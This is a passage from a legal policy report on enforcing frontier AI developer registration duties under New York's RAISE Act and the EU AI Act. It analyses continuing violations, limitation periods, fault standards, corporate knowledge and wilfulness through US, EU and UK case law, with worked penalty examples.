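The law treats a continuing violation as renewed each day until the company ends it. If the law instead treats a failure to file as a single event, the time limit for bringing a case starts when the filing deadline passes, and a company that stays hidden until the limit expires escapes punishment.

The leading American decision is *Toussie v. United States* (1970). Robert Toussie turned 18 on 23 June 1959 and had five days to register for the draft. He never did, and the government charged him in May 1967, almost eight years later, although the time limit for charges was five years. Prosecutors argued that he broke the law every day until he was 26, because a regulation made the duty to register continue "at all times". On that reading, they could have charged him up to 13 years after he first failed to register.

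The Supreme Court ruled for Toussie, holding that a crime counts as continuing only if the statute's explicit language compels that conclusion or the nature of the crime shows that Congress must have intended it. The first registrations for the draft had taken place on single days, including one in June 1917 when about 10 million men registered, so the Court saw registering as one act due at one time. It contrasted this with a law against foreign sailors who wilfully "remain" in the country too long, which forbids conduct that continues over time. It also held that the regulation could not extend the time limit, because that was a decision for Congress.

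Congress soon made that decision. *United States v. Larry Craig Richardson*, a later appeal, notes that the general five-year limit governed draft offences only until 28 September 1971. Congress then allowed prosecution within five years of a man's 26th birthday or of his late registration, whichever came first. *Toussie* still governs federal crimes that have no such special rule. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statute of Limitations for Continuing Offenses* warns prosecutors that courts are reluctant to find that an offence is continuing, and lists escape from custody and possession of contraband among the exceptions.

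New York's courts need not apply *Toussie* to a civil penalty under state law, but failing to file under section 1428 would probably count as a continuing violation under its test. The statute sets a penalty for each day, and it forbids developing, deploying or operating a model without a statement, which is continuing conduct. Whether the violation continues matters most for the Attorney General, because New York generally allows three years to sue for a penalty created by statute. If non-filing were a single event, a developer that had operated unregistered since 1 January 2027 would be safe from her suit after three years, even if it was still unregistered. DIGIT has no fixed deadline for holding its hearings, but the state's administrative law requires it to hold them within a reasonable time.

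The EU's two-week deadline looks more like the five-day deadline in *Toussie*. In *Marine Harvest v Commission* (2017), a merger case, the EU's General Court held that failing to notify a deal before completing it was an instantaneous breach, while completing it without approval was a continuing one. The comparison is imperfect because notice of a merger is useful mainly before completion, whereas the AI Office needs to know about a model for as long as it is in use. But if the courts also treated a failure to notify under Article 52 as an instantaneous breach, any time limit on fines would start when the two weeks ended.

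### Developers that have stopped

A continuing violation may end even if the person never registers. Two cases about the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which requires people who lobby or do other political work for foreign governments to register with the Justice Department, suggest that the duty to register may end when that work does.

In *United States v. McGoff* (1987), prosecutors alleged that a newspaper publisher, John McGoff, had secretly agreed to buy the Washington Star with South African money. They charged him with failing to register under FARA in October 1986, more than seven years after his alleged work for South Africa ended in June 1979. FARA calls a failure to file "a continuing offense for as long as such failure exists". Since McGoff had still not registered, prosecutors argued that the five-year limitations period had not begun.

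The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed. It held that "such failure" meant a failure to file when the law required it, and that the requirement ended when McGoff stopped acting as an agent. The time to charge him had therefore run out in June 1984. One clause that seemed to support the government provided that ending the work did not relieve an agent of the obligation to file a statement "for the period during which he was an agent". The government read the quoted words as describing what the statement must cover, while McGoff read them as limiting when the duty applied. The court found them ambiguous and preferred McGoff's reading. Judge Robert Bork dissented because he thought the statute clearly supported the government.

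The same court applied this rule to a civil case in *Attorney General of the United States v. Stephen A. Wynn* (2024). The government alleged that Wynn, a casino owner, had lobbied President Trump on China's behalf in 2017 and stopped that October. The Justice Department first advised him to register in May 2018. After four years of letters, it sued for an order requiring him to register. The D.C. Circuit held that any duty to register had ended in October 2017, before the first letter. It added that FARA allows such an order when an agent "fails to comply", in the present tense, and that the duty must last as long in civil cases as in criminal ones. The full court declined to rehear the case in December 2024, according to *Sens Grassley and Peters Introduce Foreign Agents Transparency Act*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

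These decisions do not bind New York's courts, but section 1428 would give a former developer an even easier argument than FARA gave Wynn. The ban covers a company that is developing, deploying or operating a model, and no clause covers a company that has stopped. Suppose a laboratory trains a frontier model in New York without registering, shuts it down in July 2027, and DIGIT learns of it in September. DIGIT could seek a penalty for the days before the shutdown, but an order to file now would be much harder to justify. The laboratory might object that the penalty provision is also in the present tense, but a penalty counted in past days makes little sense if it disappears as soon as the conduct stops.

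Finishing training does not end the duty if the company goes on to sell or use the model. Withdrawing the model might end it, even if the company keeps the weights and could quickly restart the model. The act's definition of catastrophic risk mentions storing a frontier model, but the registration section does not. The duty is less clear for openly released models. A company that still hosts the download is making the model available, and so deploying it. If it removes the download, it can argue that it has stopped deploying the model, even while thousands of copies remain in use.

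The bills to reverse *Wynn* show how to close this gap. One section of *H.R. 3229* (2025), a House bill, would keep former agents under a duty to register, and another would let courts order them to comply after their work has ended. A legislature needs both provisions, because the court found that Wynn no longer had a duty and that the law did not let courts order someone in his position to comply. PolicySoup's *Foreign Agents Transparency Act* describes a Senate counterpart that would also cover people who were agents in the five years before enactment, which invites objections that it is retroactive.

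An AI statute could avoid that dispute by providing from the start that a company that has missed a filing must still make it after it stops training, withdraws the model or falls below the revenue limit, and that the regulator may order it to do so. The statute should also set an end date for this duty, since an old list of owners is of little use once a laboratory has closed and destroyed its models. *Toussie* is a reason to put these provisions in the statute rather than in DIGIT's regulations.

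### A worked case

Suppose a developer trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and earned $480 million in 2026. Its parent company has no revenue of its own but wholly owns another business, which earned $60 million that year. The developer sells access to its model in New York from 1 January 2027 and files a complete disclosure statement on 11 March.

The two businesses are affiliates because the same parent controls both, so DIGIT adds their revenue:

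$480 million + $60 million = $540 million

The total exceeds $500 million, which makes the developer a large frontier developer on 1 January. DIGIT can prove this from the accounts and the share registers. Training logs would prove the compute, customer invoices would prove the sales in New York, and a certificate from the register would show that the company had no statement on file until 11 March. The days without one are:

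31 in January + 28 in February + 10 in March = 69 days

At $1,000 a day, the penalty is $69,000. This leaves out 11 March, the day the company filed.

The developer's best defence is that sales within the group should not count towards the limit. If $45 million of the affiliate's revenue came from the developer, accounts that combine the two businesses would cancel out those sales and show $495 million, below the limit. The act refers to "annual gross revenues", which favours simply adding the two companies' revenues, but also to what the companies "collectively had", which could support the $495 million figure. DIGIT could settle this by regulation.

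The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million if section 1427 covers the missing statement. Each of the 69 days is unlikely to count as a separate violation, because the legislature wrote a daily penalty into section 1428 but not section 1427. If each day did count, the maximum would be $1 million for the first day plus $3 million for each of the other 68, or $205 million.

If the statement of 11 March had omitted a 7 per cent owner and the developer had added the name on 30 April, DIGIT could claim penalties for another 50 days, for a total of $119,000. If the developer had instead stopped all its work in New York at the end of January without ever filing, the penalty would be $31,000 for 31 days, and DIGIT would then have little basis for making it file.

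## What a developer must have known

The developer that filed 69 days late might say that nobody had added its affiliate's revenue to its own, or that nobody there had heard of New York's law. Whether either explanation helps depends on the fault standard. Neither New York nor the EU treats a failure to file as a crime, so the American criminal decisions discussed below do not apply directly. But Congress or a state would have to respect them if it made non-filing a crime, and a developer's lawyers will draw on them in civil cases.

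### Four fault standards

| Standard | What the authority must prove | An excuse that works | An excuse that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The company owed a filing and did not make it | None about state of mind | "We took every precaution" |
| Negligence | A reasonable company in the same position would have filed | The company took reasonable care | "We never checked" |
| Knowledge of the facts | The company knew the facts that created the duty, such as its compute and revenue | An honest mistake of fact | "We didn't know the law" |
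| Knowledge of the duty | The company knew that the law required it to file | Honest ignorance of the law | "We thought the law was unwise" |

Some statutes treat knowledge of the duty as a form of wilfulness, which the next section covers.

Suppose a developer's monitoring software reports that a run used 8 × 10^25 operations when it used 1.2 × 10^26. Under strict liability, the developer is liable. Under a negligence standard, it is liable only if a reasonable company would have noticed the fault. If the authority must prove knowledge of the facts, the developer is not liable, because it believed it was below the threshold. Now suppose the software was right but nobody at the company had heard of the register. Only the last standard would excuse the developer, since a reasonable company of that size would have found out about the register.

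Each standard is usually, but not always, harder to prove than the one above it. For example, a company might fail to register on time because a competent lawyer wrongly advised it that it could wait until training ended. A negligence standard might excuse the company because it took reasonable care. But the company would be liable if the authority had to prove only knowledge of the facts, because it knew its compute and revenue and was mistaken only about the law.

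### Ignorance of the law and its one exception

American courts usually convict people who knew what they were doing, even if they did not know it was illegal. Otherwise people would benefit from not learning the law, and prosecutors would have to prove that each defendant knew it.

The main exception comes from *Lambert v. California* (1957), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a duty to register. A Los Angeles ordinance required anyone with a felony conviction who stayed in the city for more than five days to register with the police chief. Lambert had lived there for over seven years and had a forgery conviction. Police arrested her on suspicion of another offense and found that she had never registered. The trial court refused to hear her evidence that she had not known of the duty, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

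The Supreme Court reversed the conviction five to four. It called her conduct "wholly passive" because she broke the ordinance merely by being in the city. Nothing about living there would have led her to ask whether she had to register, and she had no chance to comply once she learned of the duty. The Court held that the prosecution must show that the person knew, or probably knew, of the duty and then failed to comply. It contrasted the ordinance with registration laws for businesses, which it said were often similar to licensing.

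Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented. He thought the majority's distinction between acting and failing to act would threaten a great many ordinary laws if courts took it seriously, and he predicted that the decision would become isolated. That prediction was largely right. Almost fifty years later, in *United States v. Talebnejad* (2006), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland and neighbouring states, observed that the decision was still the only one in which the Supreme Court had recognised mistake of law as a defence.

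### Which facts a defendant must know

The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp* (1971) shows how courts usually interpret the word "knowingly". A company shipped sulphuric and hydrofluosilicic acid without describing the cargo as a corrosive liquid on the shipping papers. The statute punished anyone who "knowingly violates" the regulations. The Court held that prosecutors had to prove that the company knew it was shipping acid, but not that it knew of the regulation. A shipper who honestly thought the cargo was distilled water would be innocent. The Court reasoned that anyone who deals in dangerous goods must expect regulation. It added that a law about pencils or dental floss might require prosecutors to prove more.

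Justice Potter Stewart objected that the statute's words required knowledge of the regulation. He added that the ruling would make little difference to regular shippers, because a jury would readily infer that people "whose business it is to know" did know. He thought it would instead hurt someone who shipped a regulated article once in a lifetime.

In *United States v. Freed* (1971, reproduced by FindLaw), the Court held that prosecutors did not have to prove that men with hand grenades knew the grenades were unregistered. Justice William Brennan agreed with the result but objected to classifying the whole offence as "regulatory". He separated it into possession, the nature of the objects and their unregistered status, and asked what the men had to know about each. A legislature drafting an AI offence could also decide what a developer must know about each element, for example by requiring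 proof that it knew its compute total but not that it knew its disclosure statement was missing.

The U.S. Supreme Court gave defendants more protection when the object was one that many people lawfully own. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), police found a rifle that could fire automatically, which made it a machine gun that its owner, Staples, had to register. He testified that it had never fired automatically while he had it. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court held that silence alone did not remove the usual requirement of a guilty mind, so prosecutors had to prove he knew the rifle could fire automatically. The ten-year maximum sentence supported that reading.

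The U.S. Supreme Court's *Rehaif v. United States* (2019) extended this protection to facts about the defendant. Hamid Rehaif came to the United States on a student visa, failed at university and later fired two guns at a shooting range. The law barred people in the country unlawfully from having guns, and the Court required proof that he knew he was in the country unlawfully. His immigration status was a legal matter, but the Court treated a mistake about it as different from ignorance of the gun law itself.

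If Congress made it a crime to "knowingly" operate an unregistered frontier model, *Staples* would probably require proof that the company knew its model exceeded the compute threshold, since training smaller models is lawful and ordinary. *Rehaif* might also protect a start-up that honestly believed a 30 per cent shareholder did not control it. Control is a legal question, but one separate from the duty to register, much as Rehaif's immigration status was separate from the gun law. However, the Court noted in *Rehaif* that it has typically not presumed that guilty knowledge is required in regulatory schemes with minor penalties. Prosecutors might therefore need less proof of knowledge if non-filing carried a small criminal fine rather than a prison sentence.

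Prosecutors would compare a frontier model to acid, because the registration laws exist to prevent catastrophes. Developers would reply that people mostly use these models for writing and programming. This dispute would seldom change the verdict for a leading laboratory, because a jury would have little difficulty inferring that the laboratory knew the rules of its own business, as Stewart said of regular shippers.

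### Could a frontier developer rely on Lambert?

A frontier developer could almost never rely on *Lambert*. Hiring engineers, obtaining thousands of chips and training a model for months is far from passive, and a business spending that much would be expected to ask what rules apply.

A small foreign laboratory has the best chance of showing real ignorance of the law. New York's revenue test exempts an independent laboratory with little income, so suppose a group with $3 billion in revenue owns a 40-person laboratory in Singapore. The laboratory trains a model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations and sells access online, including to customers in New York. Nobody at the laboratory has heard of the RAISE Act. At the chip speed and rent used earlier, the training run would cost about $190 million. A court would expect a company that had spent this much to check the rules in its markets, so a defence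 of ignorance would fail even though the ignorance was real.

The laboratory's argument would be stronger if its duty began without any change in its own work. Suppose it had offered its model as a free download since 2026, and its parent's revenue first exceeded $500 million in 2027. The laboratory would become a large frontier developer on 1 January 2028 because of other group companies' sales. It would still be distributing a model, so a court would probably reject the comparison with *Lambert*. Even if the court accepted the comparison, the defence would end once the laboratory learned of the duty. If a letter from DIGIT informed it on 10 February, the defence could cover at most the 40 days before that date.

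New York's penalty is also civil, whereas *Lambert* concerned a criminal conviction. The Court drew on civil property cases to explain why people need notice, so the laboratory could argue that the principle should apply to civil penalties too. *Texaco v. Short* (1982) is a serious obstacle to that argument. Indiana had passed a law that ended mineral rights left unused for 20 years unless their owners filed a claim. Owners who lost their rights complained that nobody had warned them. The Supreme Court upheld the law because a legislature generally need only publish a law and give people a reasonable time to learn of it. Indiana gave owners two years, while New York gave developers nine months between the governor's signing of the final RAISE Act in March 2026 and the start of the duty to register.

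A developer would do better to argue that the law was unclear. In *General Electric v. EPA* (1995), the D.C. Circuit cancelled a fine because the company could not have worked out in advance how the agency interpreted a confusing rule. New York's courts need not follow that decision, but even a developer that had read the act closely could make the same argument about its undefined terms, such as "control" and "large frontier model".

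### Unlicensed money transmission

Congress removed knowledge of the duty as an element of one federal crime, running an unlicensed money transmitting business. Section 1960 of the federal criminal code provides up to five years in prison for knowingly running a business that transfers money for customers without a required state licence or federal registration. Until 2001, it covered an unlicensed business only if the owner "intentionally" operated without the licence. Congress then rewrote it to apply "whether or not the defendant knew" that the state required one. According to the House report that the Fourth Circuit quotes, Congress wanted to avoid a repeat of *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), in which the Supreme Court required proof that a defendant knew it was a crime to split up cash transactions to keep them from being reported.

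In *Talebnejad*, a man and his parents faced charges over two money transfer businesses run from their home in Maryland. He had considered getting a licence in 1995 but decided against it, citing the cost and his belief that the law did not apply to him. The trial judge dismissed the charges, partly because they did not allege that the family had knowingly and wilfully failed to get a licence. The Fourth Circuit reversed. It rejected the defence based on *Lambert* because running a business is "unquestionably active conduct". It also held that section 1960 did not impose strict liability, since prosecutors still had to prove that the family knew they were transmitting money without a licence, but not that they knew Maryland required one.

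Prosecutors have used the section against large foreign companies. In early 2025, the cryptocurrency exchanges KuCoin and OKX pleaded guilty to running unlicensed money transmitting businesses. Both had served American customers from abroad without registering. KuCoin agreed to pay nearly $300 million, and OKX agreed to pay more than $500 million.

Policy changed on 7 April 2025, when Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors not to charge such licensing and registration offences in digital-asset cases unless they had evidence that the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Prosecutors in New York soon dropped the failure-to-register part of their case against Roman Storm, a developer of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. They continued under another part of section 1960, which covers money the defendant knows is linked to crime,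 and a jury convicted Storm of conspiracy in August 2025.

For now, the Justice Department requires prosecutors in cryptocurrency cases to have evidence that the defendant knew of the licensing requirement, although Congress does not require them to prove that knowledge. Title 18, § 1960 of the United States Code still contains the 2001 wording, so a later administration could return to the old practice without asking Congress.

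The comparison with AI is closest for foreign companies that sell online in the United States. It is weaker for the small family businesses that section 1960 also covers, some of which may not know the rules. New York's register covers only developers in groups with more than $500 million in revenue, so their ignorance would be less believable. But Congress passed section 1960 to fight money laundering, and failing to file a form listing a laboratory's owners would hardly justify five years in prison.

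### "Intentionally or negligently" in the EU

*Article 101*, the European Commission's online text of the AI Act's provision on fines for model providers, allows the Commission to fine a provider if it finds that the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently". The same condition applies to providers that ignore a request for information or answer it incorrectly.

The best guide to those words is *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. Berlin's data protection authority had fined a large landlord about €14.4 million for failing to ensure the regular deletion of tenants' data it no longer needed. A German court asked whether the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, allowed fines for a breach without proof of fault. Germany, Estonia, Norway and the Council of the EU, which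 represents member states' governments, argued that each country could decide.

The Court disagreed. Under the GDPR, authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent when they set a fine, but nothing in the list of factors suggests that a blameless company can be liable. The Court added that the legislature did not consider fines without fault necessary for strong protection, and that different national rules could distort competition. Article 101 of the AI Act expressly makes fault a condition of the fine, so it needs less interpretation.

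The Commission still has little to prove. Under the test in *Deutsche Wohnen*, a company is at fault if it "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew it was breaking the law in question. The Court took this test from competition law, where the Commission can fine companies for intentional or negligent breaches, as it can under the AI Act, so judges will probably apply the test there too. In the competition case *Schenker* (2013), the Court held that a company cannot escape a fine by showing that its lawyer gave it wrong advice. A provider that sells a frontier model in the EU will therefore gain almost nothing by pleading ignorance of the duty to notify.

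A reasonable mistake about compute can excuse a provider for failing to notify. Suppose a provider uses a sound method and estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but its monitoring software has a fault that ordinary checks would not reveal. The true figure is 1.2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The provider was not negligent and should not be fined for the period before it discovered the fault. A provider that never made an estimate could not use this defence, because under the Commission's guidelines providers should estimate a model's compute before training begins.

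### Why New York's penalty is different

Section 1428(5), in the New York State Senate's text, allows a daily penalty for operating without a current disclosure statement and does not mention any state of mind. Because DIGIT's penalty is civil, the natural reading is strict liability. Courts often read a guilty state of mind into criminal statutes that don't mention one, and under New York's Penal Law they should do so unless the legislature clearly meant otherwise, but these rules do not apply to civil penalties.

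The same seems to be true of false filings. The section covers a company that "submits false information", without requiring that it knew the information was false. But the daily count may start only when the company learns of the error (see the previous section of this report), in which case the company's knowledge would still affect the size of the penalty.

Strict liability makes the proof simpler but treats very different companies alike. A developer misled by faulty software would owe the same $1,000 a day as one that threw away three letters from DIGIT. DIGIT can spare the first developer, but the section provides no lower daily rate for honest mistakes. The Commission can take more account of blame, because Article 101 sets only a maximum fine and directs the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

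### Two British formulas

British statutes often use standards between strict liability and actual knowledge. Schedule 55 to the Finance Act 2009 penalises late tax returns without proof of fault, but no penalty is due if the taxpayer shows a "reasonable excuse". Lack of money generally does not qualify. Relying on somebody else, such as an accountant, qualifies only if the taxpayer took reasonable care to avoid the failure. Once the excuse ends, the taxpayer must file without unreasonable delay.

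Ignorance of the law is sometimes a reasonable excuse. In *Perrin v HMRC* (2018), the Upper Tribunal, which hears tax appeals, said this depends on whether it was objectively reasonable for that taxpayer to be unaware of the requirement, and for how long. A developer in a group with $500 million in revenue would rarely succeed on this ground, though it might if a hidden software fault had caused the mistake.

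The National Security Act 2023 applies an "ought reasonably to know" standard to part of Britain's register of foreign influence. People who agree to carry out activities in Britain at the direction of certain foreign powers, such as Russia, must register the arrangement within ten days. Failing to register is a crime if they know, or ought reasonably to know, that the arrangement is of the kind the law covers, so they cannot avoid liability by failing to ask obvious questions about who is giving the instructions.

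Both formulas compare the defendant with a reasonable person, but they place the burden of proof on different sides. If a developer had lost its training logs and nobody could tell whether its mistake was reasonable, it would lose under "reasonable excuse", because it would have to prove the excuse, but win under "ought reasonably to know", because the authority would have to prove that it should have known. The "reasonable excuse" rule makes more sense for compute records, because the developer creates and keeps them.

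### How a company knows anything

A company can know something only through people. American federal courts have attributed employees' acts and knowledge to companies in criminal cases since *New York Central v. United States* (1909), if the employee was doing their job and meant at least partly to benefit the company. Similarly, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Deutsche Wohnen* that a company is liable for breaches by anyone acting for it in the course of its business. The authority need not identify that person or show that management knew.

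Deciding what a company knows is harder when no single employee knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several cheques at once, each for a smaller amount. The bank had to report cash withdrawals above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew in the course of their jobs, so that if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved this "collective knowledge" instruction. It reasoned that companies divide work and knowledge among their employees and should not escape liability because of it.

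Other courts have been more sceptical. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the D.C. Circuit rejected a similar instruction in a civil fraud case. It worried that a jury could combine facts known by several innocent employees and conclude that the company had knowingly made a false claim, even though no employee knew the claim was false. The bank case also goes less far than the instruction suggests, because the jury had to find separately that the bank acted wilfully, and there was evidence that some employees knew about both the reporting rule and the withdrawals.

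Suppose an engineer knows a training run used 1.2 × 10^26 operations but knows nothing about the register or the group's revenue. A company lawyer knows that revenue is $2 billion and that developers of models above 10^26 operations must register, but thinks the company's models are below that threshold. The two have never discussed the matter.

| What the authority must prove | If their knowledge can be combined | If one person must know enough |
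|---|---|---|
| Nothing about state of mind | Liable | Liable |
| Negligence | Liable | Liable, because a reasonable company would have asked the engineer |
| Knowledge of the facts | Liable | Not liable, because nobody knew both the compute and the revenue |
| Knowledge of the duty | Liable | Not liable, because nobody knew that this company had to file |

The collective knowledge rule therefore changes the result only under the last two standards, and only until the engineer emails the total to the lawyer. DIGIT could prompt that email by writing to the lawyer to ask for the size of the company's largest run. A company that deliberately kept the engineer and the lawyer from sharing what they knew would risk a finding of wilful blindness, which courts can treat as knowledge.

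### Is strict liability right for a register?

The practical case for strict liability is that it spares a small office from searching a company's emails for evidence of what each employee knew. Strict liability also gives a company a reason to count its compute carefully, whereas a knowledge standard can reward it for not counting. Steven Shavell similarly argued in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) that if companies pay for all the harm their accidents cause, they have a reason to take suitable care without a court having to decide how much care was enough.

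Herbert Packer's classic objection, in *Mens Rea and the Supreme Court* (1962), is that punishing people who were unaware of what made their conduct criminal is unjust and does little to deter crime. This is a strong argument against imprisoning people but a weaker one against fining a large company $1,000 a day. The threat of a penalty can also persuade a company to check facts it would otherwise ignore.

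Unclear law is a bigger problem in New York. A start-up might study the act, conclude that its main investor does not control it, and lose on that point two years later. Strict liability would penalize the start-up even though the legislature failed to define control. It could register just in case, but it might then have to pay a share of DIGIT's costs and would find it harder to deny that the act's other duties applied to it.

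Strict liability may also discourage companies from correcting honest mistakes. A developer that discovers a software fault after 200 days can file and reveal that it may owe $200,000, or say nothing and hope that DIGIT never finds out. If only negligent companies had to pay, a developer that had taken reasonable care could file without fearing the penalty.

These objections support an exception more than a general requirement to prove fault. New York could keep its daily penalty but waive it for any day on which the company proves it had a reasonable excuse, provided it files promptly once the excuse ends. The developer with the software fault would then owe nothing if it filed within a few days of finding the error, while one that had never counted its compute would still owe the full amount. For larger penalties, the authority should have to prove at least negligence, as it does under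 Article 101. In *Staples*, the Supreme Court similarly treated the possibility of a long prison sentence as one reason to require proof of what the defendant knew.

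## When a failure to file is wilful

Legislatures often reserve their heaviest penalties for people who fail to file "wilfully", but the word has no single meaning. *Willfully*, jury instruction guidance from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, collects decisions in which the court gave the word three different meanings. In a securities fraud case, defendants only had to know that their conduct was wrongful. In a health care fraud case, they had to know it was unlawful. In a case about unpaid payroll taxes, they had to break "a known legal duty" on purpose.

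New York can impose its daily penalty without proving wilfulness, and the European Commission needs to prove only negligence. Wilfulness would matter if a legislature made non-filing a crime or added a higher civil penalty for deliberate breaches.

### What a wilful defendant must have known

*Bryan v. United States* (1998) concerned a man who sold guns in Brooklyn without the federal licence that dealers need. He had sent other people to buy the guns in Ohio and promised to file off the serial numbers. This was good evidence that he knew he was breaking the law, but prosecutors had no evidence that he knew about the licensing requirement. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew which rule he was breaking.

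Justice Antonin Scalia dissented in *Bryan* because he saw no principled way to decide which law a defendant must know he is breaking. A developer might hide a training run because it used smuggled chips, without ever having heard of New York's register. It would know it was breaking a law, but not that it had to file. A court applying *Bryan* to a registration offence would have to decide whether that knowledge made the failure to file wilful.

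In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court required more for tax crimes. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns and said he believed that wages were not income. The Court held that, because tax law is so complex, a defendant must have known of the specific duty. Even an unreasonable misunderstanding is therefore a defence if it is sincere. Cheek also believed that the income tax was unconstitutional, but that was no defence, since someone who has studied a law and rejected it knows what it requires. A second jury convicted him. By the Court's reasoning, a developer that refused to register because it thought New York's law violated the First Amendment would be acting wilfully, and should instead challenge the law in court.

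The Court went further in *Ratzlaf* (1994). Waldemar Ratzlaf knew that a casino had to report cash payments above $10,000, and he split up his transactions to avoid the rule. The Court held that prosecutors also had to prove he knew the splitting was a crime, which they had not done. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement for that offence later the same year.

In *Bryan*, the Court explained that the laws in *Cheek* and *Ratzlaf* were highly technical and could trap people doing apparently innocent things. An offence based on training compute and affiliates' revenue would be more like the tax offences in *Cheek* than the street sales of guns in *Bryan*. A developer would so have a good argument for the *Cheek* standard, but a legislature could settle the question by defining "wilfully" in the statute.

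In civil cases, wilfulness usually includes recklessness. *Safeco Insurance v. Burr* (2007) concerned a duty to tell customers when a credit report had led to a higher insurance price. Customers could claim between $100 and $1,000 each if the breach was wilful. The Supreme Court held that a company acts wilfully if it runs an unjustifiably high risk of breaking the law and that risk is known or obvious. Safeco had misread the law but was not reckless, because the text was unclear and neither the regulator nor an appeals court had given guidance on it.

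A company can't escape liability by deliberately avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a competitor's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him the fryer was a copy. The Supreme Court treated this as wilful blindness, which counts as knowledge. According to the summary reproduced by FindLaw, the defendant must believe that a fact very probably exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The case was civil, but the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) notes that the ruling could extend to every federal crime that requires knowledge.

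A manager who thinks a run will probably pass 10^26 operations and tells engineers not to add up the compute from two data centres is wilfully blind. A manager who never thought about the total is negligent and perhaps reckless, but not wilfully blind. It is less settled whether deliberately avoiding legal advice counts as knowing the law. In *United States v. Stadtmauer* (2010), a tax case, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia accepted that it could.

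### Proof without a confession

People seldom write down that they intend to break a filing law, so prosecutors ask juries to infer that intent from the defendant's actions. The best American record of how this works comes from the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), which punishes wilful violations with up to five years in prison.

A warning letter is the simplest evidence that a failure to file is wilful. The unit that runs FARA's register sent about 130 letters of inquiry over ten years, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016). Thirty-eight recipients turned out to have a duty to register and then did so. The rest had no such duty, or the unit was still looking into them. Once a company has received a letter, it can no longer claim that it had never heard of the law. But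 if it replies with a serious argument that the law does not cover it, the letter proves only that the two sides disagree.

Earlier filings also show knowledge. The Justice Department's *Recent Cases* describes how the lobbyist Barry Bennett registered his firm's work for a foreign government in 2017 while covertly running an unregistered company for the same client. Having registered once, he could hardly claim not to know about the register. In 2024 he agreed to pay $100,000 and a colleague agreed to pay $25,000. They also agreed to correct the firm's filings, and the government deferred prosecution. Similarly, a developer that had told the European Commission about a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP could not tell New York that it didn't know how much compute it had used.

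Knowing about a duty does not prove that a company broke it on purpose. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General reviewed 86 new contracts taken on by registered agents and found that the agents had reported 49 of them late, by an average of 57 days, although they had all been through the process before. Most of the late agents were probably careless. A developer on New York's register that forgot to renew its statement would likewise have known about the duty without breaking it on purpose.

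Asking about a duty to file can also be evidence that a later failure to file was wilful. Prosecutors allege that Elena Branson, who promoted Russian policies in New York, wrote to a Russian embassy email account to ask about registering as a foreign agent and then never registered. No jury has weighed that evidence, because she is a fugitive.

Prosecutors can use a defendant's messages and concealment as evidence of wilfulness, as they did in the trial of David Rivera, a former congressman from Florida. Rivera had a $50 million contract with an American subsidiary of Venezuela's state oil company and did not register as a foreign agent. Prosecutors cited the code he used with his associate, Esther Nuhfer, in which Venezuela's president was the "bus driver" and millions of dollars were "melons", according to Mondaq's *Jury Convicts Former Florida Congressman David Rivera Of FARA Violations*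 (2026). Hindustan Times' *David Rivera* adds that he set up an encrypted chat group with his main contact. His lawyers argued that he believed he had no duty to disclose the work because it was commercial and his client was an American company. The jury convicted both defendants in May 2026. In October, a judge sentenced Rivera to ten years for crimes that also included conspiracy to launder money, according to PBS News' *Former GOP Rep. David Rivera sentenced to 10 years* (2026).

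Secrecy would be weaker evidence of wilfulness for an AI developer, because laboratories routinely hide training runs from competitors and give unreleased models code names. Prosecutors would need evidence that the company was hiding the run from the regulator, such as a false answer to DIGIT or an instruction, given after DIGIT wrote to the company, to keep the compute total out of email.

A change in the training plan can also be evidence. Suppose a developer plans a single run above New York's threshold. A manager then circulates the threshold, and a week later the developer divides the run between two subsidiaries for no technical reason. The documents show that the developer knew the rule and wanted to avoid it. But the developer could still say, as Ratzlaf did, that it thought the arrangement was legal. To rebut that, prosecutors would want a message in which someone at the developer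 admitted that New York would treat the subsidiaries as one developer if it found out. A legislature could remove the need for such a message by making it illegal to divide a run in order to avoid the duty.

### Good faith, unclear rules and lawyers' advice

Under the *Cheek* standard, a sincere mistake about the duty to file defeats the charge. But a jury is less likely to believe that an unreasonable mistake was sincere, especially when a company with a legal department made it.

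*Safeco* gives civil defendants a different argument, that their reading of the law was reasonable. New York's undefined terms, such as "control" and "large frontier model", would help a developer make this argument until DIGIT or a court explains them. The Supreme Court limited the argument in *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), a case about pharmacies accused of overcharging government health programmes. It held that the False Claims Act, the main law against defrauding the federal government, looks to what a company believed when it made the claim, so a reasonable interpretation that its lawyers think of later is no defence. A developer that believes it need not register should therefore record its reasons before the deadline.

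A developer can use advice of counsel to prove good faith. It must have told the lawyer all the important facts, asked before the deadline, and honestly followed the advice. A developer that asked whether a 30 per cent investor controlled it, but did not mention that the investor could veto its budget, would fail the first condition. Advice of counsel is no defence to strict liability, and in the EU a lawyer's mistake does not excuse a company from a fine.

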